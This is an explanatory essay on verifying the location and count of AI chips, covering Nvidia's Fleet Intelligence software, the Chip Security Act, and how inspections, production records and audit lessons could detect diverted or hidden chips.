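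On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia judges the GPUs' location from data about the servers and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

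The software runs on the customer's own servers and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the software is not a tracker inside the chip. A dishonest customer could therefore try to alter what the software reports, so an inspector should rely on a report only if the chip itself has signed it.

### The American bills

The Chip Security Act is the main American proposal on chip location. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud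 committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

The committee's version of the bill is much looser. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that it requires neither location tracking nor a remote off switch, accepts companies' existing security practices and lets the Commerce Department waive some rules. News articles, such as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, still often describe the bill as a location-tracking requirement.

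The amended text of the Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. One option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections need not be random or unannounced, so the buyer could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, and Phar-Mor's auditors made the same mistake of letting the company prepare. The wording would allow Commerce to choose random dates but would not require it to.

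The draft bill deferred more intrusive measures, such as slowing down a chip remotely, until after a feasibility study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The cost to the government is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would require $12 million of spending through 2031, about what 380 H100s cost in 2025.

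The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100s.

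Nvidia has since told some customers to install similar software, so it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. They may or may not withstand a government with its own chip laboratories, but the bill doesn't depend on that.

By 3 December 2026 the bill had not become law. Lawmakers were negotiating whether to include parts of it and of several other chip bills in the annual defense bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Support had grown in November after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. An advocate for AI safety legislation gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip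 sales*, 2026), which may be optimistic because he wants them to pass.

According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has also passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information, though it still needed the House's approval. Such rewards could be more useful than another round of site visits, since tips expose far more corporate fraud than outside auditors do.

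A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for some transfers by factories that make advanced chips and companies that package them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the requirement applies worldwide when Commerce has not approved or authorized the chip's designer. The licensing records could help count chips at the source, though that is not the rule's purpose.

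All these measures concern chips that American law can reach. None would make another government declare what it owns.

### Diverted chips and hidden chips

A government that declares its chips under a treaty can supply a secret project by taking chips from the declared stock or by leaving some off the list from the beginning.

If a government removes declared chips from a data center, its list still includes them. It then has to fake their presence for as long as inspectors keep coming, as Wirecard did with its bank balances, by putting dummy chips in the racks or sending false replies over the network.

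If a state leaves chips off its declaration, everything it does declare can be genuine. The declaration is incomplete, as Enron's accounts were. The state doesn't have to build dummy chips, and staff at the declared sites can answer every question honestly because they may not know about a secret site.

A state that wants to cheat is therefore better off hiding chips than diverting declared ones, unless somebody else knows how many chips it received. If inspectors have accurate records from the manufacturers, the state has to declare the chips or explain where they went. It may then have to divert declared chips instead, which random tests can catch, so production records and random tests work much better together than either does alone.

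A state could also declare its chips honestly and later falsely claim to have scrapped some, much as Iraq overstated how many missiles it had destroyed. If 3 percent of a million chips break each year, the state can remove 30,000 from the register annually, and inspectors need to know that those chips no longer work. Owners should therefore have to hand over broken chips so that inspectors can match them to the register and destroy them.

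### A worked example with a million chips

Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 chips, but 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are dummies. If inspectors pick chips at random and give each one a test that only a real chip can pass, about 298 tests give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

The inspectors have to draw the 298 chips from the whole list. If the chips are spread evenly over 50 sites and the state puts all the dummies at one of them, inspectors who visit only five random sites have a 10 percent chance of visiting that one. Testing more chips at those five sites doesn't raise that chance. A draw from the full list would mean about six tests per site and a lot of travel.

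Now suppose that every declared chip is genuine, but the state has another 100,000 that it did not declare. All 298 tests will succeed. To find the missing chips, inspectors can use the manufacturers' production and sales records to calculate

missing chips = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − scrapped chips − declared chips.

The answer is 100,000 if the records are perfect, but real records would have errors. Suppose the inspectors' estimate of 1.1 million chips has a standard deviation of 3 percent, or 33,000 chips. If they tolerate false alarms 5 percent of the time, they have to ignore any gap below about 54,000. The table shows how the two checks would perform against different cheats.

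| What the state does | Chance that 298 tests expose it | Chance that the records set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces 10,000 declared chips with dummies | 95% | 5%, a false alarm |
| Replaces 30,000 declared chips with dummies | Over 99.9% | 5%, a false alarm |
| Hides 30,000 undeclared chips | 0% | 23% |
| Hides 100,000 undeclared chips | 0% | 92% |

Inspectors would usually be unable to distinguish 30,000 hidden chips from error in their estimate. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing them, inspectors would have to reduce the estimate's standard deviation to about 9,000 chips, or less than 1 percent.

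That may be achievable for chips leaving a cooperative factory, because a manufacturer can count them exactly, unlike plutonium in a pipe. Knowing where the chips ended up is much harder. Huang accepted under oath on 1 December that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China, according to a lawmaker cited by The Business Times, while maintaining that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. If a broker in a third country resells 30,000 chips to the inspected state, Nvidia's books could show the right number of chips but the wrong country.

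### What 30,000 chips could train in 90 days

Whether 30,000 missing chips matter depends on what they can do. Assume that they are H100s, that they run without interruption and that they again achieve 40 percent of 10^15 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is over 90 times the draft treaty's limit and more than 20 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 that Scher and colleagues use. The hidden chips would pass the limit in about 23 hours, so a quarterly inspection would come too late to stop the training. The state could copy the finished model to a few hard drives.

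The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two either way. Splitting the work among several small sites might halve the efficiency, while using a less precise number format could nearly double the speed. Newer chips would do more. But leading AI companies now train with many more chips than this, so the secret project would probably trail the best public models. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can do with the same amount of computing, so a limit that looks safe today may be too high in a few years.

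At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the site would need about 38 megawatts, or perhaps 45 with cooling. A satellite might see the cooling equipment, and a power company would notice the demand. But a state could hide the extra load at an existing industrial site, since an aluminum smelter can use several times as much electricity. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centers might start to work at 50,000 chips, and this project would have fewer.

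### Applying the lessons of failed audits

Most of the audit failures in the earlier cases have a counterpart in checking chips.

| Question | What went wrong in an audit | How it could go wrong with chips | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the channel? | Peregrine's owner received the bank's mail | The owner's server writes the location report | The inspector sends the challenge, and the chip signs the reply |
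| Who picks the site? | Phar-Mor knew which stores the auditors would visit | The state prepares for a scheduled visit | The inspector draws chips at random and announces the site that morning |
| Does the chip prove its identity by computing? | Auditors accepted replicas of AI servers | Inspectors read labels | The chip signs a random number and does a timed calculation |
| Whose records close the balance? | NMC kept loans out of the books its auditor saw | The state supplies its own import figures | Manufacturers and exporters report to the inspector directly |

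Controlling the communication channel to the chip is the easiest part to get wrong, because a signature relayed from another chip looks as if it came from the one being inspected. Inspectors should connect their own equipment directly to the chip they selected, with the network unplugged.

A signature identifies the chip, and the inspector can use a calculation to check that the chip in the room can do the work. For example, the inspector could have it multiply two large matrices whose entries the inspector has just generated at random. An H100 could do about 2.4 × 10^16 operations of this kind in a minute, while an ordinary server processor doing 4 trillion operations per second would need 100 minutes for the same work.

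The inspector could use a laptop to check an H100's matrix multiplication. If the chip returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*, the inspector picks a random vector *x* and tests whether *A*(*Bx*) equals *Cx*, allowing for rounding. For matrices with 20,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 16 trillion operations, while the check takes about 2.4 billion.

Unique keys also defeat the salad oil trick of showing the same goods twice, because an inspector who records the keys will notice if one chip appears at two sites. The state could still bring real chips back to a declared site just before a visit, so inspectors have to keep their choice of site secret until the last moment.

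The balance is the hardest to fix because the inspector has to persuade other parties to cooperate. Nvidia could report its sales, while the factories that make its chips and the makers of the special memory that AI chips need could report their output. If those three sets of figures agreed, a state would need accomplices at several foreign companies to hide a large purchase. Neither those companies nor the inspectors should depend on the inspected state for income, given how Gujarat's auditors behaved when the plants paid them.

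### How a state differs from a company

Chips are in some ways easier to verify than bank balances. They are physical objects, so an inspector can test them on the spot. A handful of companies make most of the best ones, whereas a company like Parmalat could claim to have money at any of thousands of banks. Chips also need electricity and buildings, unlike a hidden ledger.

But states are much harder to inspect than companies. A government decides who may enter the country, and it can call a data center a military site. It may also have an honest reason to refuse, since inspectors with access to the chips might steal valuable models or learn about its weapons. Baker and colleagues therefore focus much of their work on ways to check computing without revealing what the chips are working on.

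A state can also make its own chips. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The column, by a former congressman who opposes the new chip bills, gives no source for the figure. If the figure is roughly right and the pace continues, a 3 percent error in counting Huawei's yearly output alone would be about 34,000 chips, though many of them are weaker than Nvidia's best.

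Foreign manufacturers' records would show none of that production. Inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories or would have to estimate output from the machines and materials the factories had bought. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. This would help with factories that depend on those machines, but China is trying hard to make advanced chips without them.

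A German court could order EY to open most of its Wirecard files, but no court can make a nuclear power let inspectors into a building. The other parties to the treaty can threaten sanctions or leave it, but they may not want to do either over a gap in some shipping records.

### The case that verification could work

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is "likely feasible", even if governments need it soon, provided they have the political will. Their main reason is that access can replace technology, so governments that allow inspectors next to the chips and cameras at the doors don't have to wait for a perfect tamper-proof chip.

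The defense of verification also rests on the size of a serious violation. A project with 100,000 hidden chips needs a supplier, a large power connection and a lot of staff, and any of them could give it away. Even a smaller project has to avoid every kind of check. Suppose the production records have a 23 percent chance of exposing 30,000 hidden chips, and whistleblowers and spies each have an independent 20 percent chance. The combined probability is

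1 − 0.77 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 percent.

A government might decide not to take that risk if the other side would respond by restarting its own program. This is a guess, because nobody has measured these probabilities for AI chips. If the same security service controls the records and frightens the staff, the chances aren't independent and the combined chance is lower.

### The case that it could not

Skeptics can cite much of the same research. Scher and Thiergart say that most of their methods need years of development, and that limits on large training runs will be difficult to verify because algorithms are improving and developers can spread training over many sites. Their plan also assumes substantial political will, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. North Korea kept inspectors out of two suspected sites for decades, though it has far less power than China or the United States.

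Export controls could make declared chip inventories harder to check. According to the Townhall column, Congress tightened the rules on satellite exports in 1998, and foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts. If chip controls have the same effect, more of the world's chips will come from factories that keep their records from outsiders. The counterargument is that China wants its own chip industry anyway, so looser American rules might not keep its buyers dependent on Nvidia for long.

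The draft treaty's numbers are the biggest difficulty. Under the assumptions used above, about 320 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. They would cost around $10 million at 2025 prices and fit in a few dozen server racks. An estimate of a country's chips with an error of 33,000 is about a hundred times too coarse to detect them, and even an error of 0.1% would be too large.

Scher and colleagues could reply that they set the limit low on purpose, and that a state slightly over it has not built a superintelligence. They argue that developing frontier AI takes thousands of chips. If that remains true, inspectors can miss a few hundred and still prevent what the treaty is meant to stop. But if better algorithms let a small team do the same work with 320 chips, inspectors would have to find something about as conspicuous as a medium-sized university's computer room.
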